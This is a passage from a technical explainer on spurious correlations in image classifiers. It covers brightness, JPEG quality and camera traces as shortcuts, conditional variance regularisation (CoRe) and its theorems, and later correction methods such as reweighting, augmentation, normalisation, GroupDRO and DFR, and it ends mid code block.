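To test cause and effect, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG quality and colour resolution, assigning one combination to each class. Each image received its class's combination with probability p, and a random one otherwise. At p = 0%, compression carried no information about the class. At p = 100%, it narrowed the class to a group of about 45, because 1,000 classes shared the 22 combinations.

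They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on several such versions. With p = 0, its output predicted JPEG settings barely better than chance. As p rose, the prediction became more accurate, and matching or mismatching the compression had a larger effect on classification. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the link was weak but fell when it was strong. Accuracy rose with p on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. Both results agree with the theory of the pooled classifier.

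The network also became better at predicting traces that the researchers had not linked to the classes, such as those left by resizing, aperture and camera make. Learning one faint cue seems to have made it more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, information about compression peaked in the middle layers and then declined. When compression was strongly linked to class, this information kept increasing towards the output, because the network still used it for the final decision.

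Stojnić and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the experiment with image size instead of compression, and with vision transformers instead of ResNet-50. These experiments deliberately changed image processing, as the eyeglasses research did with JPEG quality, and did not involve brightness.

Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on images that the image generator Stable Diffusion had produced for the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The networks still predicted the JPEG settings of other images with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 16.7% by chance. This complicates the account, because the saved settings could not have been linked to class. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs, along with the links between those traces and the subject, but they did not measure those links directly.

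#### Three collections with different links

The experiment with camera settings is closer to the brightness case. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. They combined the camera's manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity into a single label and varied how strongly that label was associated with the topic.

| Training set | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
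|---|---|---|
| Weaker link | Equalised how often each topic appeared with a given camera label | 0.166 |
| Natural link | Sampled at random | 0.255 |
| Stronger link | Kept only the 40 most common topics for each camera label | 0.396 |

They then trained a ResNet-50 on each set to match images with captions. The stronger link made the model more sensitive to a change of camera in the paired photographs and gave the worst object recognition. The weaker link gave the best recognition and tended to reduce sensitivity. Two other architectures produced consistent results. The results were less conclusive on how well the models' outputs predicted the camera settings.

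The natural value of 0.255 is more than half of the 0.48 in the glasses example, so links of a worrying size do occur in real collections. The comparison is rough, because the first value comes from a table with thousands of categories and the second from two yes-or-no variables. The experiment is limited as evidence about brightness because exposure was one of four parts of the camera label, and its effect could have come through noise or blur. The selection also changed which photographs of each topic the model saw. A set chosen to weaken the link probably shows each subject under more varied conditions, and that variety might improve recognition by itself.

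### How much correction helps

Stojnić and colleagues tested two ways to make an encoder less sensitive. The first applies colour jitter (random changes to an image's colours), conversion to greyscale and blur during training. The second adds one linear layer to a finished encoder and alternates between two training steps. In one step, a classifier learns to predict JPEG settings from the layer's output. In the other, the layer learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible, while staying close to the encoder's original output and pushing apart images that share settings.

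The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The last two rows show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers reverse which images share the test image's compression or camera type.

| Measure | No correction | Colour jitter, greyscale and blur | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Prediction of JPEG settings (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
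| Prediction of camera make (chance 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Effect of matching compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of matching camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Both corrections reduced sensitivity and lowered recognition accuracy by about one percentage point. The added layer learned only from JPEG settings but also reduced sensitivity to the camera. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues did not report the effect of changing brightness by itself, so the benefit of colour jitter could have come from the other changes it makes.

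The corrections also helped on some unusual images. Training with colour jitter, greyscale and blur raised accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a collection that includes art and cartoons. The added layer helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes hurt those that were less sensitive, such as DINOv2, a self-supervised model.

The uncorrected effects of 2.7 and 3.5 points are small next to the rise from 4% to 37% error in the brightness experiment, but the two designs measure different things. Stojnić and colleagues reversed a link in the labelled collection used for comparison, whereas the eyeglasses network had learned a strong link during training. A classifier trained later on an encoder's features can still learn a shortcut, even if the encoder itself has little sensitivity to the confounder.

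### A new classifier on pretrained features

An older experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen shows this second stage. They trained only a logistic regression, on image features from the pretrained network Inception V3, to tell men from women. The link between gender and glasses was reversed in the second test set. The pooled classifier's error was 5.5% on the matched test set and 30.3% on the reversed one.

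A small convolutional network trained from scratch on the same task had error rates of 2.0% and 38.5%. The pretrained features therefore reduced the effect of the reversal, but the error with them still rose by almost 25 percentage points. Inception V3's features only had to represent glasses well enough for the new classifier to use them, even if Inception V3 had not already learned the link between glasses and gender.

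Every photograph in the reversed set conflicts with the training pattern, so the error rate on conflicting photographs is 30.3%. The error rate on photographs that agree with the pattern is between 0% and 5.5%, because they make up most of the matched set. If half of the men and half of the women wore glasses, the error rate would be between 15% and 18%, under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for milder shifts. Even without a full reversal, the error rate would be about three times that on matched photographs.

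The style feature in this experiment was glasses, not brightness. A researcher could test brightness in the same way by training a new classifier on pretrained features of the brightened and darkened faces, then measuring its error on the reversed set. A large increase in error would mean that the features still carry information about brightness, even if the encoder recognises objects equally well in light and dark pictures.

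## Penalising different predictions for photographs of the same person

Two photographs of one woman in her glasses should get the same answer, wherever they were taken. If a network's score changes a lot between them, the network is probably responding to something other than the glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen based a training method, conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), on this idea. An engineer can use it without knowing that brightness is the problem or where the photographs were taken, as long as the engineer knows, for some of the photographs, which ones show the same person.

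### The penalty

CoRe puts images in the same group if they share both a label and an identity. A man's photographs with glasses form one group, and his photographs without glasses form another. The network gives each image a score, the log-odds of glasses. CoRe computes the variance of the scores within each group, averages it over the groups, and adds λ times this average to the loss:

```
minimise over θ:   (1/n) · Σ ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i))  +  λ · C(θ)

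C(θ)  =  (1/m) · Σ_j  (1/|S_j|) · Σ_{i in S_j} (f_θ(x_i) − mean_j)²
```

Here f_θ(x_i) is the score of image i, S_j is the j-th group, |S_j| is the number of images in it, mean_j is their average score, and m is the number of groups. Setting λ = 0 gives the pooled classifier. The experiments also keep the usual penalty on large parameters.

Suppose two photographs of one person have scores of 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and each score is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. Both scores are positive, so the network predicts "glasses" both times, but the pair still adds to the penalty.

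A photograph with no match forms a group of one, which has no variance. In the brightness experiment, 2,000 of the 20,000 training images were "grouped observations", which the paper defines as the number of images minus the number of groups. If every group with more than one photograph were a pair, there would be 2,000 pairs and 16,000 single photographs. An average variance of 1 within the pairs would then give C = 2,000/18,000, or about 0.11.

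The usual penalty on large parameters also makes scores vary less, but it is less selective. The total variance of the scores is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. CoRe penalises only the first part. In the experiment with ten people per training set, a stronger parameter penalty reduced both parts, but not the ratio of the first to the second. CoRe reduced that ratio and lowered the error on new people from 18–26% to 15–21% across five such training sets. Penalising the losses instead of the scores, or the standard deviation instead of the variance, made no significant difference on the one set where the researchers compared these variants.

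### What the two theorems guarantee

The second half of Theorem 1 shows that, as the sample grows, the worst-case loss of CoRe with an infinitely large λ approaches the lowest that any logistic regression can achieve under unlimited changes in style. This result relies on the same assumptions about the image as the one for the pooled classifier, including that style affects the pixels additively. It also requires the probability of having at least as many grouped observations as style features to approach 1.

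An infinite λ leaves only classifiers that give every image in a group the same score. Because the core features depend only on the label and the person, two images x and x′ in a group differ only in style. Equal scores mean (x − x′)·θ = 0, so the classifier gives no weight to the direction in which the two images differ. Each further independent difference rules out another direction, until the differences span all the style directions. If brightness were the only style feature, a single pair that differed in brightness would be enough to rule it out.

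The lowest achievable worst-case loss can still be high, since a classifier that ignores brightness has an estimated error of about 9% on these faces.

Theorem 2 covers small shifts and a finite λ. It uses the average standard deviation of the loss within groups, written C_loss here, instead of the variance of the scores. The size of a shift, ξ, is its square divided by the variance of the style feature within groups, so a shift of half a standard deviation has ξ = 0.25. The theorem states that

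```
worst loss for shifts up to ξ  =  training loss  +  √ξ · C_loss  +  O(max(ξ, ζ))
```

where ζ is an upper limit on the variance of style within groups. Setting λ = √ξ therefore makes the training objective equal, to first order, to the worst-case loss.

For example, suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units among pictures of one person, and the loss rises by 0.02 per unit. The standard deviation of the loss is then about 0.2. A shift of 5 units has √ξ = 0.5 and raises the loss by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, which is √ξ times the standard deviation of the loss (0.5 × 0.2).

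This result requires a smooth loss, unlimited data, small shifts and little variation in style within groups. The reversal in the brightness experiment was a large shift. It moved the average brightness of pictures with glasses from about 120% of the original to about 80%, while the artificial changes had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Ignoring the natural variation between photographs, which would lower the figure, ξ would be at least 4. The theorem is therefore little help in choosing λ for a full reversal. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest λ that does not considerably increase the loss on validation data, so the choice depends on how much accuracy on matched data an engineer will give up.

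### Results on brightened and darkened faces

With 2,000 grouped observations of the same person, CoRe's error was 6% on both the training set and the matched test set, and 25% on the reversed test set. The pooled network's error was 4% on the matched test set and 37% on the reversed one. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe CoRe's performance as "hardly affected" by the change in brightness. This is too generous, because its error rose by 19 percentage points, which is only about two-fifths less than the pooled network's 33-point rise.

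CoRe's error was 2 points higher than the pooled network's on matched data and 12 points lower on reversed data. If future photographs are a mixture of the two, CoRe makes fewer mistakes overall when more than 2/(2 + 12), or about 14%, come from the reversed distribution. With equal shares, its error would be 15.5%, compared with 20.5% for the pooled network.

### Three ways to form groups

The researchers compared this grouping with two others, using between 200 and 5,000 grouped observations.

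| Images in one group | What differs within a group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one photograph at different brightness | Brightness only | Best of the three |
| Different photographs of one person | Brightness, pose, background, expression and sometimes the frames | Clear but partial improvement |
| Photographs of different people with the same label | All of these and the face itself | Much closer to the pooled network |

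The two-feature model of frames and brightness can explain this order. Let the score be aC + wB, where C measures the frames and B the brightness. Their strengths are μ and m, as before. If C has variance τ² within groups, B has variance σ², and the two vary independently there, the penalty is

```
a²τ² + w²σ²
```

A strong penalty keeps both weights small, and the loss then falls roughly in proportion to aμ + wm. The best value for each weight is proportional to the feature's strength divided by its variance within groups. The weight on brightness relative to the frames is therefore

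```
w/a  =  (m/μ) · (τ²/σ²)
```

When the penalty is applied to copies of one photograph, the frames do not change, so τ² is zero and brightness gets no weight. When it is applied to different people of the same class, both variances are 1 in this model, so the relative weight is m/μ, as in the pooled classifier. The penalty then shrinks both weights without changing their ratio.

Photographs of one person fall in between, because frames look different when the head turns or hair covers them. In the earlier example with μ = 1.5 and m = 1, a strong penalty would lower the reversed error from 24.4% to 15.4% if the within-group variance of the frames were 60% of that of brightness, and to 10.1% if it were 30%.

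An engineer can make copies only if they know which style feature to change. When they do, CoRe learns more from each copy than pooled training does. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested this on handwritten digits by adding 200 rotated copies to 10,000 originals. CoRe misclassified 10% of rotated test digits, compared with 22% for the pooled network.

### Image quality, gender and other tasks

In the JPEG experiment, where low image quality was associated with glasses in the training data, the researchers used 5,000 grouped observations, all from people wearing glasses. When each group contained photographs of one person, CoRe's error was 13% on data with the same association and 28% on data with the association reversed. When each group instead contained copies of one image at different quality levels, the error on the reversed data fell to 13%.

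The gender experiment used the small network and 16,982 training photographs, in which mostly the men wore glasses. With 500 grouped observations, half of them of men, CoRe had an error of 5.9% on matched data and 24.1% on reversed data. When all the grouped observations were of men, its errors rose to 10.1% and 35.7%. The pooled network's error on reversed data also rose, from 38.5% to 49.4%. An engineer should therefore collect repeated photographs from both classes.

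The researchers also tried grouping all the men together and all the women together. This did not improve the reversed error at any penalty strength, and neither did penalising the overall variance of the scores. As in the two-feature model, grouping by class alone fails because it discourages the use of faces as much as the use of glasses. Grouping by class did reduce the error on matched data when the researchers left out the usual penalty on parameters, as one would expect if it acts as a similar general restraint.

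| Task and style feature | Grouped observations | Pooled: matched, reversed | CoRe: matched, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses; brightness | 2,000 | 4%, 37% | 6%, 25% |
| Glasses; JPEG quality | 5,000 | 2%, 65% | 13%, 28% |
| Gender; glasses (small network) | 500 | 2.0%, 38.5% | 5.9%, 24.1% |
| Gender; glasses (Inception V3 features) | 500 | 5.5%, 30.3% | 5.9%, 21.7% |
| Adult or child stick figure; movement | 50 | 3%, 41% | 4%, 9% |
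| Elephant or horse; colour | 250 | 24%, 52% | 30%, 30% |

In the first five rows, each group shows the same person. In the last row, each added image is a greyscale copy of an elephant photograph, and the second test set has grey horses and reddish-brown elephants. CoRe's error stays at 30% in this row, so "hardly affected" describes it well, but the pooled network does better on ordinary pictures, with an error of 24%.

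On matched data, CoRe's error was 0.3 to 11 points higher than the pooled network's in every row. The gap was largest for JPEG quality, which was also the shortcut the pooled network relied on most.

### Why the repair is partial

One weakness is that no group contains both a brightened and a darkened picture. The researchers set each picture with glasses to (100 + e)% of its original brightness and each picture without glasses to (100 − e)%, where e is a random positive number with an average of 20, and all pictures in a group have the same label.

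A network could therefore give every brightened picture a score of +2 and every darkened one a score of −2. The variance within each group would be zero, but the score would depend entirely on brightness. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because a linear classifier cannot behave this way. If its score stays the same between 105% and 130%, it also stays the same between 70% and 105%. Such a rule would be hard for a real network to apply exactly, because its only input is the final picture, and a dark photograph after brightening can look like a light one after darkening.

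A real collection with a hidden common cause would have less of this problem. If one person's photographs with glasses were drawn independently from the invented indoor–outdoor collection, a pair would contain one bright and one dark picture with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38%. The simulation may therefore underestimate how well CoRe would work on such a collection.

The other weakness is that photographs of one person differ in much besides brightness, and penalising all of these differences can make the network less responsive to the frames. The JPEG results suggest that this was the more important weakness in that experiment. Both ways of grouping were one-sided, because they used only low-quality pictures with glasses, yet switching from photographs of one person to copies of one image more than halved the reversed error. With photographs of one person, the matched error was also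 13%, above the 9–10% estimated for a classifier that uses only the frames. CoRe had apparently lost some useful information about glasses as well as some of its reliance on image quality.

The brightness results support the same conclusion. In the two-feature model fitted to the pooled network's errors (μ ≈ 1.35, m ≈ 1.11), reducing the weight on brightness from 0.82 to 0.22 would raise the matched error to 6% and lower the reversed error to about 14%, well below CoRe's actual 25%. In this model, then, a lower weight on brightness does not by itself explain CoRe's results. Weaker use of the frames could account for the difference, but the model is too simple to establish this.

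Even when CoRe removes the differences between predictions within the training groups, they can reappear with new people. In the gender experiment with balanced groups, the average variance within groups was 0.01 on the training data, but 1.61 for women and 0.93 for men on the test data. The consistency the network had learned was mostly specific to the people in its training groups.

More groups might reduce this gap, but the number needed depends on the images. For stick figures, 50 pairs worked about as well as 2,000, while results with 20 pairs varied widely between runs. Faces can differ in many more ways than stick figures. Having few groups also makes training harder. With 50 pairs among 20,000 images, fewer than one in three of the researchers' 120-image batches would contain a pair.

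### Later comparisons and alternatives

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) extended CoRe's causal model to training data from several known sources. Mahajan and colleagues compared ways of matching images but did not repeat the brightness experiment. They penalised the distance between a network's internal representations of matched images instead of the variance of its scores.

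In one artificial test, each input had a simple feature and a more complicated but stable one. The simple feature had no added noise in the first training source, but noise was added to it in 10% of the second source's examples and in all the test examples. Ordinary training reached 57.6% test accuracy. Matching random examples of the same class reached 59.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. Matching examples with the same value of the stable feature reached 77.8%. This supports the finding that a shared class is too weak a basis for grouping.

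Mahajan and colleagues also show why matching whole classes between sources can fail. In a version of their example adapted to glasses, a detector measures the visibility of the frames plus the brightness. Among people with glasses, visibility runs from 1 to 3 in a source with brightness 1 and from 0 to 2 in a source with brightness 2, so the detector's reading runs from 2 to 4 in both. Among people without glasses, the reading runs from −1 to 1 in both. Each class has the same distribution of readings in both sources, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. In a new source with brightness 0, where visibility runs from 0 to 2 for people with glasses, the threshold finds only a quarter of them. Comparing the same face at two brightness levels would have exposed the problem, because the reading would change.

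True matches are often unavailable, so Mahajan and colleagues developed a method that searches for likely ones. They trained classifiers on digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees, then tested them on digits rotated by 0 or 90 degrees. Accuracy was 59.7% with ordinary training, 63.8% with random matches, 69.7% with the method's matches and 80.4% with true ones.

Matching did not reliably help on chest X-rays, even when combined with altered copies of each image. The researchers shifted images without pneumonia downwards in the training sources but not in the test source. The combined method raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one hospital collection and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another. On a third, it scored 60.6%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training, and two methods without matching did better.

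A variance penalty that does not compare images of the same person or object can also remove useful information. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested a penalty on the share of a network's feature variance that lies along an estimated spurious direction. The penalty reduced that share but lowered accuracy on the worst group, because the same direction also carried information about the label.

In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) list CoRe among methods whose penalties do not control the error when the link between label and attribute changes. They also claim that these methods need to know which source each example came from, but CoRe needs identities instead. The first criticism does apply to the network that scores brightened pictures +2 and darkened ones −2, because its penalty is zero and its error is very high when the link reverses.

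Their alternative compares the average losses for bright and dark pictures within each class. Suppose the average loss for pictures with glasses is 0.1 when they are bright and 0.9 when they are dark, and the reverse for pictures without glasses. The gap in each class is then 0.8. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, a change in the link between glasses and brightness cannot raise the average loss by more than this gap, provided that label frequencies and the look of the pictures in each combination of label and brightness stay the same. In the invented collection, a full reversal would raise the average loss by 0.38, from 0.31 to 0.69.

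Training to reduce this gap requires either a brightness label for every picture or the cruder estimate that Yi and colleagues provide for unrecorded attributes. The version with labels also requires examples of all four combinations of class and brightness. The simulated face data have only two of these if the attribute is whether the researchers brightened or darkened a picture.

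## Measuring brightness and breaking its link to the label

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on brightness can measure the brightness of each photograph by averaging its pixel values. If the setting affects the picture only through brightness, as in the causal graph, the engineer can correct for the link between brightness and the label without knowing which photographs were taken outdoors.

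### Checking for a brightness shortcut

The first part of the check is to compare the average brightness of pictures with and without glasses. If a brightness threshold predicts the label much better than chance, a classifier can gain from using brightness.

Average brightness over the whole picture can miss a local difference. *Seeing Why* (2026) examines a set of animal pictures in which the top row of pixels had a mean brightness of 50 for leopards and 150 for other classes. In a picture about 32 pixels high, as these were, a row darker by 100 lowers the overall average by only about 3. When the researchers replaced a two-pixel border with each picture's mean value, accuracy on leopards dropped to 10%. After they trimmed the pictures and retrained the model, most of the evidence for "leopard" moved to the animal's body and legs. An engineer should therefore compare brightness region by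 region as well as the overall average.

The second part is to change the brightness of test pictures and count how many predictions change. In the two-feature model with μ = 1.5 and m = 1, the classifier mistakes 3.6% of bare faces for faces with glasses. Brightening the bare faces by 2m, the average difference in brightness between the classes, raises this to 24.4%, the same as the error on reversed data. The check can therefore estimate the error on reversed data without new photographs.

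A change to "glasses" is better evidence of a shortcut than a change to "no glasses". Brightening a bare face does not add frames, but darkening a picture can hide them, so a prediction may change to "no glasses" because the frames are no longer visible.

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a similar check, which adds the same amount to every pixel and tracks the share of positive predictions in each class. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, extra brightness helped a small network recognise trousers, perhaps because of the gap between the legs. Nobody had linked brightness to the label in that experiment, so a response to brightness does not by itself show that there is a hidden confounder. The engineer needs both parts of the check.

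Attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, are a poor substitute. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs. They first gave every photograph the same distribution of lightness. For one training set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. For another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. With four of the five attribution methods they tried, the importance assigned to lightness depended on how bright the test picture was and hardly at all on the training set.

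The difference did appear in the test scores. These are AUROC values, the percentage of animal–vehicle pairs that the network ranks correctly. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Lightness in training | Tested with the link | Tested without the link | Tested with equal lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to class | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Varied regardless of class | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Equal for all pictures | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

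A simple rule reproduces the first row. Suppose the network ranks two pictures by lightness when their lightness differs, and otherwise by content, which gives the correct order 87% of the time. In the linked test set, lightness differs in three quarters of the pairs and always gives the correct order, so the result is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.97. In the test set without a link, lightness gives the correct order for 31.25% of pairs and the wrong order for another 31.25%. The network ranks the remaining 37.5% by content, so the result is 0.3125 + 0.375 × 0.87 = 0.64.

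Clark and colleagues did not test a reversed link, but the same rule would rank only 22% of pairs correctly if the link were reversed. The set-up probably contributed to the heavy reliance on average lightness, because it took only three values and was unusually easy to read.

### Reweighting the training photographs

An engineer can break the link without altering any picture by giving each training photograph a weight:

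```
w  =  P(Y) · P(B) / P(Y, B)
```

In the invented indoor–outdoor collection, a bright picture with glasses gets a weight of 0.25/0.37 = 0.68, and a bright picture without them gets 0.25/0.13 = 1.92. For dark pictures, the two weights swap. Each combination then contributes a quarter of the total weight, so brightness no longer predicts the label. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures bias in a dataset with the inverse of this weight, P(B | Y)/P(B). The inverse is 1.48 for bright pictures with glasses, and a value of 1 would mean no link.

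Brightness varies continuously, so two categories describe it only crudely. The weight also equals P(Y)/P(Y | B), so the engineer can fit a small model that predicts glasses from average brightness alone and use its predicted probabilities as the denominator.

Reweighting reduces precision when photographs that conflict with the link are rare. A weighted set of n photographs gives about as much precision as n / mean(w²) unweighted ones. For the invented collection, this is 77% of the photographs. If only 1% of the photographs conflict with the link, each of those gets a weight of 50, and 20,000 weighted photographs give only as much precision as about 800 unweighted ones.

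If the data contain no dark pictures with glasses, P(Y, B) is zero for that combination and there is no photograph to give more weight. The simulated face data come close to this, but measured brightness still overlaps between the classes because a dim photograph can remain fairly dim after brightening.

Weighting the examples may also have little effect on a network that can classify every training picture correctly. In the linear case, gradient descent approaches a small-weight rule that depends on which examples are in the training set, but not on how much each one counts. The engineer can therefore discard photographs until all four groups are the same size. This would keep 52% of the invented collection, but only 2% if conflicting pictures made up 1% of it. Dharmasiri and colleagues treat such balanced selection as an upper bound on the performance of methods that lack group labels.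 They also find that a less biased subset does not reliably produce a more robust model.

Weighting by brightness leaves another shortcut if the picture also shows the setting in other ways, such as a strip of sky. In the invented collection, it lowers the share of people with glasses outdoors from 0.80 to 0.64, not to 0.50, so the sky still helps predict the label. The weights also create a link between brightness and glasses within each setting. Among outdoor pictures, the share with glasses was 0.80 for both bright and dark pictures before weighting, but afterwards it is 0.58 for bright pictures and 0.92 for dark ones. A network that recognises sky could therefore learn to associate darkness with glasses, the reverse of the original link.

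### Changing brightness at random

Augmentation means adding altered copies of pictures to the training set, or altering each picture anew each time it is used in training. Whether brightness augmentation breaks the link between brightness and label depends on how the engineer chooses the new brightness.

One way to choose a copy's brightness is to draw it from the distribution for the picture's own class, so that copies of pictures with glasses are again mostly bright. This adds variety but preserves the link between glasses and brightness, which is why such copies did not help the pooled network in the JPEG experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen.

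Another way is to draw a random change without regard to the label. This weakens the link but does not remove it, because pictures with glasses start out brighter and stay brighter on average. If E is the random change, Cov(Y, B + E) = Cov(Y, B). The change only adds noise, which makes brightness a less reliable cue. In the two-feature model, random changes with variance v lower the best relative weight on brightness from m/μ to m/(μ(1 + v)). With μ = 1.5 and m = 1, the errors on unaltered test pictures are:

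| Training pictures | Matched data | Reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 3.6% | 24.4% |
| Random changes with standard deviation 1 | 4.1% | 13.4% |
| Random changes with standard deviation 2 | 5.3% | 8.8% |
| Brightness replaced by a value independent of the label | 6.7% | 6.7% |

To remove the link completely, the engineer has to replace the original brightness instead of adding to it. Clark and colleagues did this in their second training set by equalising lightness and then varying it regardless of class. The network trained on this set scored about 89 on all three test sets. Unlike reweighting, this method also works when every picture with glasses is bright, because the engineer can create the missing dark ones.

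Augmentation does not help with a shortcut that it leaves unchanged. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, combined random colour changes with two image-mixing methods. On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 74.9% to 74.3%. When the training set had no birds on unusual backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the heavy augmentation strengthened the reliance on backgrounds, but they did not test the colour changes and the mixing methods separately.

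### Normalising brightness

Normalisation gives every picture the same overall brightness, in training and in use. A common version subtracts the picture's mean pixel value M and divides by the standard deviation S of its pixel values:

```
x′  =  (x − M) / S
```

If a change in exposure turns every pixel value x into ax + b, with a positive, then M becomes aM + b and S becomes aS, so x′ does not change. Subtracting the mean alone, like applying the Laplacian, would cancel b but not a.

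Normalising can help even after training. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on linked pictures scored 64.3 on pictures of varied lightness but 87.0 on pictures of equal lightness. Half of its training pictures already had that lightness, which gave it an advantage. *Image-Based Method For Measuring And Classification Of Iron Ore Pellets* (2025) combines normalisation with strong brightness augmentation for an industrial camera system that had sometimes failed to produce any predictions when brightness changed.

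The formula assumes that changing brightness loses no information, which is not true of real photographs. Ordinary image files store pixel values only up to 255, so brightening a picture by 20% turns values of 220 and 240 both into 255. Dividing by 1.2 afterwards gives about 213 for both. A flat white patch on a forehead can therefore show that the picture was once bright.

Normalising a dark picture leaves a different trace, extra grain. Scaling a dim photograph up to three times its original brightness also triples its noise. If the noise comes from random variation in the light itself, a photograph taken in three times as much light would have only about 1.7 times the noise of the dim original.

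Normalisation also leaves shadows in place. Overhead sun casts hard shadows under the brows, and a shaded lamp casts softer ones. The background affects the result too, because a bright window behind someone raises M and makes the normalised face darker than the same face in front of a brown wall.

An engineer can test for such traces by training a second classifier to predict the original brightness from the normalised pictures. If it succeeds, the glasses classifier could also use these traces, but the test would not prove that it does.

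### Training on groups and environments

Some methods change the training objective instead of the pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

```
minimise over θ:   max over groups g of  (average loss in g)
```

The pictures fall into four groups, bright or dark and with or without glasses. A network that classifies every dark picture as "no glasses" has a high loss on dark pictures with glasses, so training concentrates on that group. The method needs a group label for every training picture.

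Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a network in the ordinary way. It then retrains only the last layer to minimise average loss on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The retraining takes little compute, but it only works if the earlier layers have already learned to detect frames.

Invariant risk minimisation, from Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, requires a record of which environment each picture came from, but no measure of its brightness. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines an environment as a part of the data with its own data-generating process. The method looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Suppose glasses are equally common in two collections, but 74% of bright pictures show them in one and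 60% in the other. The best classifier based on brightness then differs between the collections, so brightness does not meet this criterion. If the figure is 74% in both, brightness appears as stable a feature as the glasses frames.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three weaknesses of methods like DFR. Group labels may be hard to obtain, rare groups may have too few pictures to show their full variety, and multiple shortcuts split the data into even smaller groups. The first is a minor problem for brightness, because the engineer can compute the labels, but the other two remain. Two classes and two brightness levels make four groups, and adding JPEG quality and background as two-way attributes would make sixteen.

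Recent results depend heavily on whether the training set contains the rare groups. Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on Waterbirds with and without the 240 birds, 5% of the training set, shown against the other class's typical background. Their comparison included CORAL, which makes the variances and correlations of a network's features similar across environments, but not invariant risk minimisation.

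| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, rare groups missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by almost 16 percentage points when the rare groups were present, but all three methods did worse than ordinary training when those groups were missing. Each class then had only one kind of background, so balancing the groups only balanced the classes and didn't break the link between bird and background. The same happened on pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed shared its two backgrounds with another breed. In the hardest version, worst-group accuracy was 51.3% with ordinary training, 47.1% with GroupDRO and 39.1% with DFR.

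Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the missing combinations. It separates each bird from its background, using a detector trained on 287 labelled pictures, and pastes it onto the background of another picture. Without the rare groups, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%. Brightness is easier to edit than backgrounds because it doesn't require finding the edges of objects, so randomly replacing brightness should be a strong first choice when a group is empty. None of these comparisons tested that directly.

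Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the methods use different information. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) therefore adds DFR's small balanced set to the training data of methods that do not otherwise use it. Scores also depend on which trained model is kept. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even methods designed to train without group labels rely on them for this choice. Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy instead, which makes their test stricter but may put some methods at a disadvantage.

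A network can also have a good worst-group score and still encode brightness. *BiasFlow* points out that the earlier layers can encode an attribute even when the final layer makes little use of it. An engineer who later reuses those layers for another task could bring the shortcut back.

Groups can't be balanced by brightness if nobody suspects that brightness matters. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) argue that group labels also miss subtle cues in individual pixels. Their method takes pictures from different classes that the network assigns to the same class and looks for internal features that could explain the shared prediction. It then retrains the last layer so that these features no longer predict the label. For example, it could use a picture of a bare face in sunlight that the network mistakes for a face with glasses. The method needs such mistakes in a separate set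 of pictures, so a set containing only bright pictures of faces with glasses and dark pictures of bare faces would be of little use.

### Discarding brightness or relearning its meaning

Most of these methods try to stop the classifier from using brightness. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue that this throws away useful information, because even a spurious feature can help with an ambiguous picture if the classifier knows what the feature currently indicates. They train a model to predict the label and the nuisance attribute together, then correct its output for the new data:

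```
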